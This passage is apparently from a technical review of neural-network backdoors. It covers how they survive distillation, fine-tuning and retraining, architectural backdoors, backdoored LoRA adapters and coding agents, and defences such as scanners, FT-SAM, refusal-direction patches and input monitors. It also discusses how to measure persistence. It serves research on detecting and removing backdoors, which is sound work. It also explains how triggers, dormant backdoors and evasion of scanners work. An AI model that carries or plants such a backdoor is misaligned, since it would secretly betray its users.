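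A higher learning rate can help a backdoor survive distillation, although a higher rate during fine-tuning weakened the backdoors that Kurita and colleagues had planted in BERT. When De Muri and colleagues multiplied the student's learning rate by 2.5, the harmful-answer backdoor's success rate rose from 23.9% to 59.6%. The student was learning from the backdoored teacher, so the higher rate taught it more of the teacher's behaviour. The student's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 60% to 51%, so a user might choose a lower rate.

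### Distilling image models

The same principle applies to image models. *INK* (2023) describes a backdoor whose trigger is a natural feature of images instead of an added patch. Ordinary distillation data can contain this feature, and the teacher gives images that have it the attacker's label. In tests, the backdoor worked about as well in the students as in the teacher, and sometimes better.

*BackWeak* (2025) found that several image backdoors designed for distillation seem to work mainly because their triggers are strong adversarial patterns, which can fool even a model with no backdoor. It also found that backdoors with triggers that have almost no effect on a clean model could still carry over to students. Keeping the trigger out of the distillation data therefore does not fully protect the student, perhaps because the teacher responds slightly to similar features in ordinary images.

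An attacker who can alter the distillation data can backdoor the student even if the teacher is clean. In *How to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation* (2025), the attacker adds images containing the trigger and manipulates them so that the clean teacher assigns them the target label. The student then learns to associate the trigger with that label.

### Distillation as a remedy

If distillation usually removes a backdoor, a user might distil a suspicious model to clean it. Han, Song and colleagues tried this in *Can Distillation Mitigate Backdoor Attacks in Pre-trained Encoders?* (2024) on image encoders, including ones infected with BadEncoder, the attack of Jia and colleagues. They first fine-tuned the infected encoder on clean images to make a better teacher, then used 5% of the clean pre-training data to train a student to match the teacher's internal activations.

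In their abstract, Han and colleagues report that distillation cut attack success from 80.87% to 27.51% and accuracy by 6.35 points. The 80.87% figure appears to average two attacks, while the other two figures come from BadEncoder alone, whose success rate started above 99%. The student in that test also began as a copy of the infected encoder, so it inherited the weights. The paper gives separate results for students that began with new weights.

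The table shows the BadEncoder results as percentages. The last row gives the rates Jia and colleagues measured for the same trigger with a clean encoder.

| Encoder | Success, traffic signs | Success, house numbers | Success, everyday objects | Average clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infected | 98.6 | 99.1 | 99.7 | 75.9 |
| Fine-tuned teacher | 5.2 | 37.1 | 22.5 | 68.0 |
| Student copied from the infected encoder | 6.4 | 51.7 | 24.4 | 69.6 |
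| Student with random weights | 5.6 | 35.0 | 11.9 | 70.2 |
| Student first trained on a little clean data | 5.1 | 28.5 | 12.2 | 68.8 |
| Clean encoder (Jia and colleagues) | 2.8 | 37.5 | 10.4 | – |

Han and colleagues attribute the high remaining attack success on house numbers to the clutter in those images. The last row suggests a simpler explanation. Jia and colleagues' target was the most common digit, and even a classifier built on a clean encoder often chose it. Han and colleagues probably used the same targets, since their infected encoder's success rates match Jia and colleagues' to one decimal place. If so, the students with new weights had little or no backdoor left, while the copied student still had one on two of the three tasks.

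Most of the drop in attack success came before distillation, when fine-tuning reduced the average to about 22%. Distilling into new weights then lowered it to between 15% and 17%. This reduced average accuracy by 5.7 points for the student that started from random weights and by 7.1 points for the other student. On traffic signs alone, the student that started from random weights lost 11.6 points of accuracy.

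The treatment reduced the success of one newer attack, BLTO, only from 52.5% to 41.0%. BLTO's designers optimised the trigger and the representation together, and Han and colleagues suggest that this mixes the backdoor with features the encoder needs for ordinary images. A student that copies those features would also copy part of the backdoor, much as T-MTB's students learn the backdoor from ordinary words. But in several of Han and colleagues' other tests, the student was a copy of the infected encoder, so inherited weights may explain part of this result.

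### A backdoor in the architecture

A user who retrains a model from scratch discards everything the old model learned and often keeps its code. Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks*, hid a backdoor in that code. They added a connection that carries the original image past the early layers to a fixed calculation, which detects a small checkerboard. The result goes into a later layer:

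h′(x) = h(x) + d(x)

h(x) is what the layer would normally receive, and d(x) is the detector's output, which is close to zero on ordinary images and very large when the checkerboard is present. Training changes h, but d has no weights to train. The detector has to read the original image because the attacker doesn't know what the user's weights will do to the checkerboard in the layers between.

If d is exactly zero on the user's data, training proceeds as if the connection weren't there. If d is often nonzero on ordinary images, training can adjust the other weights to cancel its effect. Bober-Irizar and colleagues used an automated search to design the architecture. The search found structures that responded slightly to a trigger, but fine-tuning almost always removed the effect within a few passes through the data.

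Researchers tested whether backdoors survive retraining by putting three kinds into image classifiers. One was a BadNets backdoor, one was made by editing the weights directly, and one was built into the model's architecture. All three worked more than 90% of the time. The researchers then replaced every weight with a random value and trained the models to recognise 12 celebrities, repeating the experiment 50 times. The first two backdoors disappeared. With the architectural backdoor, the trigger still reduced accuracy about eightfold, to the level of random guessing, and accuracy on images without the trigger was modestly lower.

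The attacker could not choose which wrong answer the model gave. One retrained model labelled every triggered face as Will Smith, but the attacker had not selected him. The strengthened backdoor in the Swedish traffic-sign network had the same limitation.

Langford, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Architectural Neural Backdoors from First Principles*, removed several of these limitations. They built detectors for arbitrary triggers from simple operations that have no trainable weights. One of their designs changes the model's class scores f(x) to

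f′(x) = f(x) · (1 − d(x))

The scores are unchanged when d is 0 and all zero when d is 1, whatever the weights in f, so retraining cannot restore the correct answer. Other designs force a particular output. Langford and colleagues trained models with 12 types of architectural backdoor on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, and all 12 had a 100% success rate with no loss of clean accuracy. The trained weights were bit-for-bit identical to those of a clean model trained from the same random start.

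The backdoor is guaranteed to work only if the user keeps the altered code and the trigger reaches the detector in a form it can detect. If the design forces a particular output, the attacker controls only that output's position. For example, an attacker can make the trigger always select the third output, but a user who retrains the model for a new task decides which class that output represents.

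Some architectural backdoors also depend on the old weights. *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues, 2026) uses a detector that adds a fixed vector to a model's internal representation when a trigger word appears. The vector is the scaled difference between the average representations of two sets of prompts, one with the attacker's chosen content and one without. Adding it can push an image generator toward violent images, for example. After retraining from scratch, the detector would still work, but the vector would no longer stand for violence, because the new weights would represent violence differently.

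An architectural backdoor with a perfect detector would not pass through distillation into a different architecture. Without the trigger, the backdoored teacher gives exactly the same outputs as a clean teacher, so the student cannot learn the backdoor from them. If the user distils into a copy of the teacher's own architecture, however, the student has the backdoor before training starts. T-MTB, by contrast, can pass between different architectures through the teacher's outputs, but it disappears if a user copies the architecture and trains it from scratch on clean data from elsewhere.

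### Reading the model definition

An architectural backdoor is easier to inspect than one stored in millions of weights, because the detector and its connections must appear in the model's definition. For half of Langford and colleagues' designs, the minimal version added nine lines of code or fewer. Bober-Irizar and colleagues point out that their backdoor needs a path from input to output with no trainable weights, so a user could reject any architecture with such a path. They also suggest automated checks for components whose output never changes on valid inputs.

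People still miss these backdoors. In a study by Langford and colleagues, machine-learning developers identified the suspicious components in 37% of cases, but language models did better. When developers who didn't know about the backdoors compared pairs of models, they preferred the backdoored one 33% of the time, and their choices depended more on coding style. A standard printed summary of a model's layers may not help, because it can leave out the added operations.

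Checking a model's source code doesn't always reveal the backdoor. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025) describes attacks in which a compromised compiler or export tool adds the backdoor after the developer has written the model, so a user would have to inspect the version that runs. Even there, the backdoor can be hard to spot, because shortcuts between layers are common in legitimate networks and an attacker can spread the trigger detector over several parts that look harmless individually.

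No one knows how common such backdoors are outside the laboratory. Childress and colleagues report that Guardian, a scanner from the security company Protect AI, examined 4.47 million model versions on Hugging Face and flagged about 352,000 issues of all kinds. Some of the flagged files contained structures resembling architectural backdoors, but no public analysis had shown that a trigger could activate them.

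## How can a user of a downloaded model find or remove a backdoor?

A user who doesn't know the trigger has to look for indirect signs of tampering, or apply a treatment that might remove a backdoor without first finding it. In 2019, Yao and colleagues tried three existing defences on their latent backdoor in the face model, in addition to tuning more layers, and none of the three defences was usable.

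### Three defences that failed on latent backdoors

Neural Cleanse tries to reconstruct the trigger. For each output label, it searches for the smallest pattern that makes the model give that label to every image. For an ordinary label, this pattern is usually large because it has to override what the image shows. For a backdoored label, a pattern about as small as the trigger is enough, so an unusually small pattern suggests a backdoor.

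The search can only be run for a label the model outputs, so Yao and colleagues couldn't run it on the teacher, which had no output for the target. They ran it on the student instead, and it returned a pattern very different from the real trigger. They attribute this to the search working from the pixels all the way to the label, while a latent backdoor manipulates a representation partway through. But the student does connect the trigger to a label, so the search could still have returned the real trigger. Perhaps other small patterns worked as well and the search found one of those. The paper gives no suspicion score for the student, which would matter more to a user than the pattern's appearance.

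Fine-pruning removes the neurons that are least active on clean images, in the hope that only the backdoor uses them, and then fine-tunes the model on clean data to recover lost accuracy. In the infected face-recognition student model, attack success began to fall only after pruning had removed a quarter of the neurons. By the end of the test, the model's accuracy was below 11.5%, probably because a latent backdoor uses the same neurons that the model needs to recognise the target.

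Blurring an image before it reaches the student mixes each pixel with its neighbours, which smears the carefully computed trigger pattern that latent backdoors depend on. Attack success fell faster than accuracy, but to bring attack success under 20%, Yao and colleagues had to blur the images so heavily that accuracy dropped below 65%. A door camera with that setting would misidentify more than a third of the staff.

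### Choosing a source

Some of the risk depends on where the files come from. Lelle (2026) notes in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* that popular base models have public version histories and that anyone can verify their weights with a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file. A matching hash shows that nobody altered the file after its publisher released it, but not that the publisher is honest or that the training data were clean. An attacker who publishes their own teacher model can supply a correct hash for it.

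Adapters are harder to check. A user can inspect a downloaded adapter's weights, but Lelle assumes the user can't independently verify its training data, training procedure or author.

A second, trustworthy model of the same kind is also useful. Comparing the two models can reveal a loss of accuracy, and several of the methods below use the second one as a reference.

### Testing the teacher

*Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders* (Feng, Tao and colleagues, 2023) shows that scanners built for classifiers can miss backdoors in encoders. It reports tests on three students trained on one infected encoder, whose target was the digit one. Neural Cleanse treats a score above 2 as a sign of a backdoor. The student for house numbers scored 2.18, the one for everyday objects 1.23 and the one for traffic signs 1.49. A second scanner, ABS, also flagged only the house-number student. The other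 two students had no class for the attacker's target, so there was no backdoored label to find. A user who scans one student and finds nothing therefore can't assume that the encoder is safe for the next task.

Feng and colleagues designed a scanner called DECREE that needs no labels. It relies on the fact that a backdoored encoder gives nearly the same representation to every triggered image. In their example, the average similarity between triggered images was 0.99 in the infected encoder and 0.29 in a clean one. Using the earlier notation for stamping a trigger on an image, DECREE looks for a pattern Δ and a mask m that

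minimise ‖m‖₁ while keeping the average S(f(A(xᵢ, m, Δ)), f(A(xⱼ, m, Δ))) above a threshold

S is cosine similarity, and ‖m‖₁ is the sum of the mask's entries, which measures the trigger's size. (The printed version instead defines the mask as the pixels to keep, which would make the trigger as large as possible.) In a clean encoder, only a large pattern can make unrelated images look alike. If a small pattern can do this, DECREE reports a backdoor.

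Feng and colleagues tested DECREE on 444 encoders and report consistently high accuracy, even with little or no access to the original training data, but they limited their claim to fixed triggers that work on every class of image. In tests reported in *DeDe* (Hou, Li and Yao, 2024), DECREE recognised encoders infected by BadEncoder and by the poisoning attack of Carlini and Terzis. It missed DRUPE, an attack that keeps the representations of triggered images spread out among ordinary ones, and failed on two attacks whose triggers are not patches. A positive result from DECREE is therefore fairly informative, while a negative one mainly rules out the simpler attacks.

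### Testing a downloaded adapter

A user who downloads an adapter can also compare the model's behaviour with and without it. Lelle trained clean and backdoored adapters to classify prompts as malicious or harmless, then tried two ways of telling the backdoored adapters from the clean ones.

A user can look for a backdoor by putting many different phrases in front of the same prompts and checking whether any phrase changes the answers far more than the rest. Among 34 adapters for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, this test separated backdoored adapters from clean ones perfectly when some of the phrases resembled the trigger. When none did, it caught 83% to 87% of the backdoored adapters without flagging a clean one. Both results somewhat overstate the method's accuracy, since Lelle set the thresholds on the same 34 adapters. With a different trigger, made of several common words, the statistic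 used to detect a single outlying phrase failed completely.

The other way is to measure, without running the model, how much the size of the adapter's changes varies from one part of the network to another. This also separated the 34 adapters perfectly, but on a model with 7 billion parameters it did only a little better than guessing (an AUC of 0.65, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Random differences between training runs affected the larger model's weights more than the backdoor did. The phrase test worked on the larger model with the same thresholds. It is more useful for someone who can't train clean adapters for comparison, although the evidence comes from one researcher's preprint and one kind of task.

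Huo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LoRA-Patch*, try to suppress an adapter's backdoor instead of detecting it. They consider chat models whose backdoor makes them comply with harmful requests, and they assume that the base model is trustworthy. For each layer, they compute a "refusal direction":

r = average activation on harmful prompts − average activation on harmless prompts

They do this once for the base model and once with the adapter attached. In Llama-3.1-8B, a clean adapter changed the direction moderately, and five backdoored adapters changed it much more. The measurement doesn't require the trigger, but only one clean adapter was tested, so it's unclear how much harmless adapters differ from one another.

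The patch then adds two vectors to the activations h in the model's last eight layers, whatever the input:

h′ = h + α₁b + α₂o

Here b is the base model's refusal direction, scaled to length 1. The vector o is the part of the adapted model's direction perpendicular to b, also scaled to length 1, and α₁ and α₂ set the strength. If b is (1, 0) and the adapted model's direction is (0.8, 0.6), the perpendicular part is (0, 0.6), so o is (0, 1).

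The table shows the attack success rate in per cent, averaged over five backdoors, before and after the patch.

| Model | Mathematics adapter | Commonsense-question adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 76.8, then 39.0 | 73.5, then 42.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73.7, then 40.2 | 75.4, then 60.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 78.2, then 50.1 | 78.6, then 71.1 |

The patch improves on clean fine-tuning, fine-pruning and a third defence, which changed average attack success on the mathematics adapters by no more than four points. But even in the best case, nearly two in five attacks still succeeded. The patch also lowered average accuracy in mathematics by about two points, and by eight for one adapter. When Huo and colleagues trained backdoored adapters to preserve the base model's refusal directions, the patch's average relative reduction in attack success fell from 56% to 22%.

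The patch pushes the model toward refusing, so it can counter backdoors designed to stop it from refusing. There is little reason to expect it to stop an adapter that inserts insecure code into harmless programs. Steering can also reduce attack success by damaging the model's other abilities. Applying the patch to the middle layers of Llama-3-8B reduced both attack success and accuracy in mathematics to 0%.

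### Adapting the teacher

Ordinary adaptation sometimes removes a backdoor by accident. A user can make removal more likely by tuning deeper layers than the publisher recommends, regularising a low-rank adapter, or distilling the model into new weights, as described earlier. Other methods keep full fine-tuning but change its objective.

Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, examined why plain fine-tuning often fails to remove a backdoor. Fine-tuning a backdoored image classifier for 100 passes through 5% of its clean training data reduced attack success only from 97.7% to 82.2%. The model already classified the clean images well, so the gradients were tiny and most weights barely moved. The neurons most involved in the backdoor received no larger gradients than the others.

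Their method, FT-SAM, makes fine-tuning harder to satisfy. Instead of minimising the clean loss L(w) at the current weights w, it minimises the worst loss nearby:

min over w of max over ε of L(w + ε)

At each step, the algorithm finds the small change ε to the weights that raises the clean loss most, computes the gradient at the changed weights, and uses it to update the original weights. The limit on ε is looser for large weights because Zhu and colleagues had found that neurons with large weights tend to be more involved in the backdoor. In their approximation, each entry of ε is proportional to the weight squared times its gradient, so if two weights have the same gradient and one is eight times as large, its change is 64 times as large.

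They tested FT-SAM against ten backdoors in CIFAR-10 classifiers, again with 5% of the clean data.

| Backdoor | Success before treatment (%) | After plain fine-tuning (%) | After FT-SAM (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, one target class | 93.8 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| Trigger blended over the image | 97.7 | 82.2 | 4.9 |
| Low-frequency trigger | 99.1 | 93.9 | 3.8 |
| Average of all ten | 95.7 | 38.8 | 2.5 |

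Average clean accuracy rose slightly, from 91.2% to 92.1%. The average for plain fine-tuning is misleading because it nearly eliminated some backdoors and barely weakened others. A user who doesn't know which kind they have can't rely on it. FT-SAM brought the attack success rate below 5% for all ten backdoors.

Zhu and colleagues tested finished classifiers with ordinary backdoors, and the user had 2,500 clean images from the task the model already performed. They didn't test a teacher adapted to new classes or a backdoor designed to persist. The neurons that a latent backdoor relies on needn't have unusually large weights.

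*Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning* (2023) also tries to move the model further from its poisoned state. Ideally, the user would push the representations of triggered images away from those of clean ones, but that requires the trigger. The method therefore pushes the output layer's weights w away from their original values w₀, by minimising

loss on clean data + α⟨w, w₀⟩

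The term ⟨w, w₀⟩ is the sum of the products of matching weights, and α sets the strength of the penalty. If w₀ is (2, −1), keeping it unchanged gives 4 + 1 = 5, while changing it to (−1, 2) gives −2 − 2 = −4, a lower penalty. The output layer then has to classify the same images with different weights, so the representations beneath it have to change too. The penalty only makes sense if the user keeps the old output layer. Someone who adapts a teacher to new classes has already discarded w₀, and starting from random weights does not by itself force the lower layers to change.

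### Testing the student

A user who tests only the teacher can miss a backdoor that isn't active yet. Several published attacks, including Hibernated Backdoor and FAB (Finetuning-Activated Backdoor), keep the backdoor inactive until the victim fine-tunes the model on clean data. *Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina et al., 2026) describes a more reliable attack of this kind for image encoders. In a ResNet-50 adapted to classify satellite images, the trigger produced the target class 0.01% of the time before fine-tuning and 87.1% afterwards.

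These attacks require the attacker to anticipate the victim's kind of task and the target class. When Jin and colleagues designed an attack for photographs of house numbers and the victim fine-tuned on handwritten digits, the trigger changed only 0.04% of the answers. In their tests on satellite images, FAB worked 22.4% of the time after fine-tuning and Hibernated Backdoor 12.3%. Still, the user can't tell from the released teacher what its student will do, so they need to test the student as well.

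Available scanners are bad at finding backdoors in adapted models. Of five backdoored ResNet-50 models that had been adapted, Neural Cleanse flagged one, and the five labels it ranked most suspicious didn't include the true target. DECREE flagged none. Neither scanner flagged any of ten clean models. If one downloaded teacher in ten had such a backdoor, and Neural Cleanse caught a fifth of them with no false alarms, a student that passed the test would still have about an 8% chance of being infected, compared with 10% before the test.

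Jin and colleagues also tested treating the model to remove its backdoor and later fine-tuning it on clean data. MIMIC is a distillation method that copies from a reference encoder, ideally a clean one. All figures are attack success rates in per cent, averaged over five runs.

| Treatment | Right after treatment | After further clean fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-pruning the teacher | 0.2 | 60.5 |
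| Fine-pruning the student | 20.1 | 47.6 |
| MIMIC on the teacher, clean reference | 0.3 | 19.9 |
| MIMIC on the teacher, pruned reference | 3.8 | 47.5 |
| MIMIC on the student, clean reference | 0.3 | 6.7 |
| MIMIC on the student, pruned reference | 2.9 | 25.1 |

The low figures for treated teachers mean little, because the backdoor was already inactive there. The figures for treated students are more worrying. Fine-pruning cut attack success to 20.1%, but it also cut accuracy from about 93% to 62%, and the clean fine-tuning that restored the accuracy brought back much of the backdoor. There were only five runs and the results vary widely (the 47.5% has a margin of 25 points either way), but whichever treatment was used, attack success rose with later fine-tuning. A user therefore can't rely on a test done before the model was last trained.

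One defence, CLIP-Inspector, did work. It is a scanner and repair method built for CLIP models, and it flagged all five infected models that Jin and colleagues tested it on. It reduced attack success to 2.2% and left clean accuracy at 95.1%. It applies only to CLIP, but its success suggests that a defence designed for one architecture can work where general ones fail.

### Monitoring inputs

A user who can't rule out a backdoor can check for triggered inputs while the model is in use. DeDe, a method by Hou and colleagues, does this for image encoders. The user trains a decoder to rebuild each image from its representation and a few visible patches. DeDe hides 90% of the image in training and usually 99% in testing, so the decoder has to depend on the representation. If a trigger makes the encoder represent a photograph of a cat as an airplane, the rebuilt image won't look much like the cat,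 and DeDe flags the input because the error is large.

Hou and colleagues tested DeDe on equal numbers of clean and triggered images. Each cell below shows the percentage of triggered images DeDe caught, then the percentage of clean images it wrongly flagged.

| Attack | Decoder trained on data like the attacker's | Decoder trained on other images |
|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder | 93.1, 6.9 | 97.2, 2.8 |
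| DRUPE | 97.6, 2.4 | 92.1, 7.9 |
| CTRL (invisible trigger) | 87.2, 12.8 | 88.1, 13.3 |
| Carlini and Terzis | 100, 0 | 100, 0 |
| BadCLIP (invisible trigger) | 85.0, 14.9 | 72.1, 27.9 |

DeDe caught DRUPE, which DECREE had missed. But in almost every reported result, the share of triggered images missed equals the share of clean images flagged. This suggests that the researchers chose the alarm threshold using images they knew were triggered, which a user doesn't have. Jin and colleagues report that against Poison-then-Hide, DeDe rejected 79% to 89% of clean images and was little better than guessing.

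For language models, *BadActs* (2024) examines the activations directly. Some neurons have a different range of activations on triggered text than on clean text, so an input that pushes them outside their clean range is suspect. An attacker could respond by training the backdoor to keep activations within that range, but this weakened the defence only moderately in tests with four backdoors in film-review classifiers. Activations on triggered texts moved closer to those on clean texts overall, but certain neurons still distinguished the two.

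Cui and colleagues tested the BadActs detector on a Qwen2.5-1.5B model infected with P-Trojan, the backdoor that had survived clean-up fine-tuning intact. BadActs caught 99% of triggered inputs but also wrongly flagged 10% of clean ones, a false-positive rate they consider a practical limitation.

Suppose one input in 10,000 contains the trigger. Out of a million inputs, 100 contain it, and BadActs catches 99 of them. It also flags 10% of the 999,900 clean inputs, or 99,990. Only 99 of the 100,089 alarms are real, about one in 1,000. For half the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 10% to about 0.01%.

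No one could investigate that many alarms by hand, but the user could automatically send each flagged input to a second model from an unrelated source, which is unlikely to share the backdoor. The second model would have to handle about a tenth of all traffic.

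## How should survival through transfer learning be measured?

Suppose a user fine-tunes a suspect teacher on clean data, and the student still gives the attacker's chosen label to 45% of triggered images. This success rate alone doesn't show whether part of the backdoor survived, because the trigger might be an adversarial pattern that would also fool an untampered model.

### The same trigger on a clean teacher

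To separate the backdoor's effect from errors that would occur without it, a researcher can adapt a clean copy of the teacher in exactly the same way and show both students the same triggered images. If the tampered teacher's student gives the attacker's label to 45% of them and the clean teacher's student gives it to 40%, only 5 percentage points are attributable to the backdoor. That difference is a net effect, so the tampered weights might have moved 8% of the images to the target class and 3% away from it. Comparing the two students' labels image by image would show whether that happened.

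Subtracting the trigger's success rate on a clean model can make a large difference when the attacker computes the trigger. *Poisoning-based Backdoor Attacks for Arbitrary Target Label with Positive Triggers* (2024) describes an attack that poisons a classifier's training data with such triggers. Triggers computed on a network with the same architecture as the victim succeeded 96.5% of the time on the backdoored classifier, but also 75.5% of the time on a clean one. Triggers computed on a different architecture, EfficientNet-B0, succeeded 81.6% and 40.9% of the time. The backdoor therefore contributed 21 percentage points in the first case and 41 in the second, even though the first attack succeeded more often.

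Attack success rates can also overstate a backdoor's effect when the trigger has not been optimised. Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks*, examined attacks whose trigger is a style of writing. When they rewrote test sentences as poetry, a backdoored hate-speech classifier gave the attacker's label to 90.0% of them, but a clean classifier did the same for 88.6%. Some rewritten sentences no longer resembled the training data, and others had changed meaning, which made the attacker's label correct. With a BadNets-style trigger on film reviews, the rates were 100% for the backdoored classifier and 8.9% for the clean one.

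They proposed reporting the difference between the two models:

ASRD = |S_b − S_c|

S_b is the attack success rate on the backdoored model and S_c is the rate on the clean one. To measure persistence, both rates should come from adapted students. Dropping the absolute value is also better, because with it, a suspect student at 35% and a control at 40% would score the same 5 points as the example above, even though the attack did worse on the suspect student.

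Another useful control is to test the student with a different trigger from the attacker's. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017) calls such a trigger a "wrong key" and says it should succeed 0% of the time. This checks whether the student responds to the attacker's trigger in particular or to any unusual pattern. It can't replace a control with a clean teacher, because an adversarial pattern may fool a clean model even when random patterns don't.

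Researchers also need to test inputs without the trigger. When Zhan and colleagues tested their coding agents on 100 clean inputs, the backdoor did not activate on any of them at any point they checked during reinforcement learning. But when they removed one part of their PersistBD method, the released model produced the malicious command on 99% of clean inputs. Its attack success rate alone would not have shown that the trigger now made almost no difference.

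### Who reports the control?

| Attack | Trigger | Same trigger tested on a clean teacher's student? |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets (Gu and colleagues) | Simple pattern | Yes, measured by accuracy |
| RIPPLe (Kurita and colleagues) | Rare words | Yes |
| BadEncoder (Jia and colleagues) | Patch | Yes |
| Latent backdoor (Yao and colleagues) | Computed for the target | No, only clean accuracy |
| TransTroj (Wang, Liu and colleagues) | Computed for the target | No, only clean accuracy |
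| P-Trojan (Cui and colleagues) | Computed to align gradients | No, only clean accuracy |

The control is missing for the three attacks with computed triggers, which need it most. For latent backdoors, another result is a partial substitute. Their success fell to 0% when the user trained a layer below the match, so the trigger did not work on its own against those students. It might still have worked against a clean student with more frozen layers.

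For P-Trojan, the nearest substitute for a test on a clean model is BadNet-CE, whose computed trigger almost stopped working on one model after clean-up training. But P-Trojan uses different triggers, so BadNet-CE's result doesn't show how they would affect a clean model. The missing test matters most for TransTroj, because its trigger already resembles the target class in a clean encoder.

### The persistence ratio

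Cui and colleagues summarise survival in a single number:

persistence = success after fine-tuning / success at release

A backdoor whose success rate falls from 100% to 70% has a persistence of 70%. But a weak backdoor can have a persistence of 100% if it stays equally weak, as happened with BadEdit, an attack that edits a model's weights directly. The figures below are percentages.

| Model | Success at release | After clean-up | After cross-task training | Final persistence reported |
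|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 69 | 48 | 51 | 73.9 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 53 | 54 | 52 | 98.1 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 49 | 53 | 55 | 100 |

On Llama, the ratio is 55/49, or 112%, which Cui and colleagues seem to have capped at 100%, even though the backdoor still failed on 45% of triggered inputs. They acknowledge that BadEdit's low success rates limit its practical use, but the ratio alone doesn't show this. P-Trojan succeeded 67% of the time on Qwen2.5-1.5B after cross-task training without replay, so its persistence is also 67%. By that measure it looks much less durable than BadEdit on the same model, even though it worked on more inputs and under harder conditions.

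The ratio also counts cases where the trigger works as an adversarial trigger, which would fool a clean model too, rather than through a backdoor. If the trigger succeeds 95% of the time on the suspect model before fine-tuning and 45% afterwards, the ratio is 45/95, or 47%. But if the same trigger makes a clean model give the target label 40% of the time at both stages, subtracting that rate from both figures gives (45 − 40)/(95 − 40), or 9%.

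The ratio makes no sense for some attacks. The teacher in a latent backdoor attack has no output for the target class, so there is no starting success rate to divide by. The success rate of the satellite-image backdoor in *Poison-then-Hide* rose from 0.01% to 87.1% after fine-tuning, which would give it a persistence of 871,000%. Reporting each success rate beside its control avoids these problems.

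### Control or disruption?

A success rate alone doesn't show whether the trigger steers a student's predictions to the target label or merely causes mistakes. For example, two students might each give the target label to 30 of 100 triggered images, but one classifies 65 of the others correctly and 5 wrongly, while the other classifies 10 correctly and 60 wrongly. Both have a 30% success rate, but the trigger is far more disruptive in the second student. A full report would give all three counts for both the suspect student and the control.

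Measurements of survival should distinguish triggers that produce the attacker's chosen label from those that only change the model's answer. The trigger in BadNets, a classic backdoor, lowered the Swedish student model's accuracy without letting the attacker choose the answer. The distinction also matters for adversarial triggers. *Enhancing Clean Label Backdoor Attack with Two-phase Specific Triggers* (2022) reports that triggers tested on a clean model produced the attacker's label at most 45.7% of the time, while a second rate, which apparently counts any change of answer, reached 78.1%.

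Researchers should exclude test images that already belong to the target class and state how confident a prediction must be to count. The 2017 paper on targeted attacks accepted a label only if its probability exceeded 0.85, as a face-recognition lock might, but did not apply this threshold to wrong keys. Both choices make it harder for an attack to look good.

### How certain is 99%?

Cui and colleagues give every attack success rate as a whole percentage, as a test on 100 inputs would produce. Suppose a backdoor succeeds on 99 of 100. The usual formula for the standard error gives

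√(0.99 × 0.01 / 100) ≈ 0.01

For 99 successes out of 100, going about two standard errors either way gives an impossible range of 97% to 101%, because the formula works badly when the rate is close to 0% or 100%. An exact calculation gives a 95% confidence interval from about 94.6% to just under 100%, so the true failure rate could be more than five times the observed 1%. Even 100 successes out of 100 are compatible with a true success rate as low as 96.4%. With 990 successes out of 1,000, the interval narrows to between 98.2% and 99.5%.

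The difference between two percentages is even less certain than either one alone. If the 45% and 40% in the opening example each came from 100 separate images, the 5-point gap would have a margin of error of about 14 points either way, so the backdoor might have no effect. Each student would need about 750 images to distinguish a gap of that size from chance. Testing both students on the same images can reduce the uncertainty if the researcher compares their results image by image.

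Pairing would also help interpret the rise from 6 to 12 successes out of 100 in Zhan and colleagues' largest model. If the original six inputs all still worked and six new ones joined them, a change at least this one-sided would occur by chance only about 3% of the time. If four of the original six stopped working and ten new ones started, a change at least that uneven would occur by chance about 18% of the time. We can't tell from the totals which happened, and Zhan and colleagues say it is unresolved whether such increases are reproducible.

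Measuring how much students differ requires training several of them, because testing one student on more inputs only makes that student's success rate more precise. Even with ten thousand test images, another user who starts from different random weights may get a very different result. An average of 60% across students could mean that the backdoor works 60% of the time in every student, or that it always works in three out of five and never in the other two. Abad and colleagues repeated each experiment five times, which is enough to notice such a split but not to measure it well.

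### What a sound test varies

Users adapt models in many ways, and these results show that each choice can affect whether a backdoor survives.

| What to vary | Evidence that it matters |
|---|---|
| Layers frozen | Latent backdoors failed once the user trained below the matched layer |
| Learning rate | Raising it weakened even Kurita and colleagues' strongest attack |
| Number of steps | NeuBA's success on one image task fell from 97.3% in the second pass through the data to 46.3% in the twelfth |
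| Distance between tasks | P-Trojan kept its 100% success when the new task was a finer grading of film reviews, but fell to 67% after mathematics and programming |
| Data replay | Mixing in old film reviews prevented that drop |
| Random seed | The same NeuBA trigger produced different labels in different runs |
| Model size | PersistBD survived fine-tuning best in the middle-sized of three models |

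Measuring attack success after every pass is more useful than measuring it only at the end. Wang, Liu and colleagues, who reported the NeuBA result, did this for 20 passes. If they had stopped after two, they would have concluded that the backdoor survived.

Measurements of survival should also account for the trigger's position. After fine-tuning, PersistBD's backdoor in the 7-billion-parameter model succeeded 74% of the time when the trigger was in a random position, but only 34% when it was in the first possible position. The order of the user's training mattered less in the one case that Cui and colleagues tested. P-Trojan still succeeded 98% of the time after they put the mathematics and programming round before the clean-up round.

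Researchers should change one of these factors at a time where they can. Cui and colleagues used triggers of different lengths in their three models, so differences between those models can't be attributed to size alone. Researchers should also track clean accuracy on both the old task and the new one. When Cui and colleagues left out replay, the model's accuracy on film reviews fell from 94% to 81%, so the user's training had damaged an ordinary skill along with the backdoor. Someone who saw only the drop in attack success might mistake general forgetting for a successful defence.

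### Towards a common benchmark

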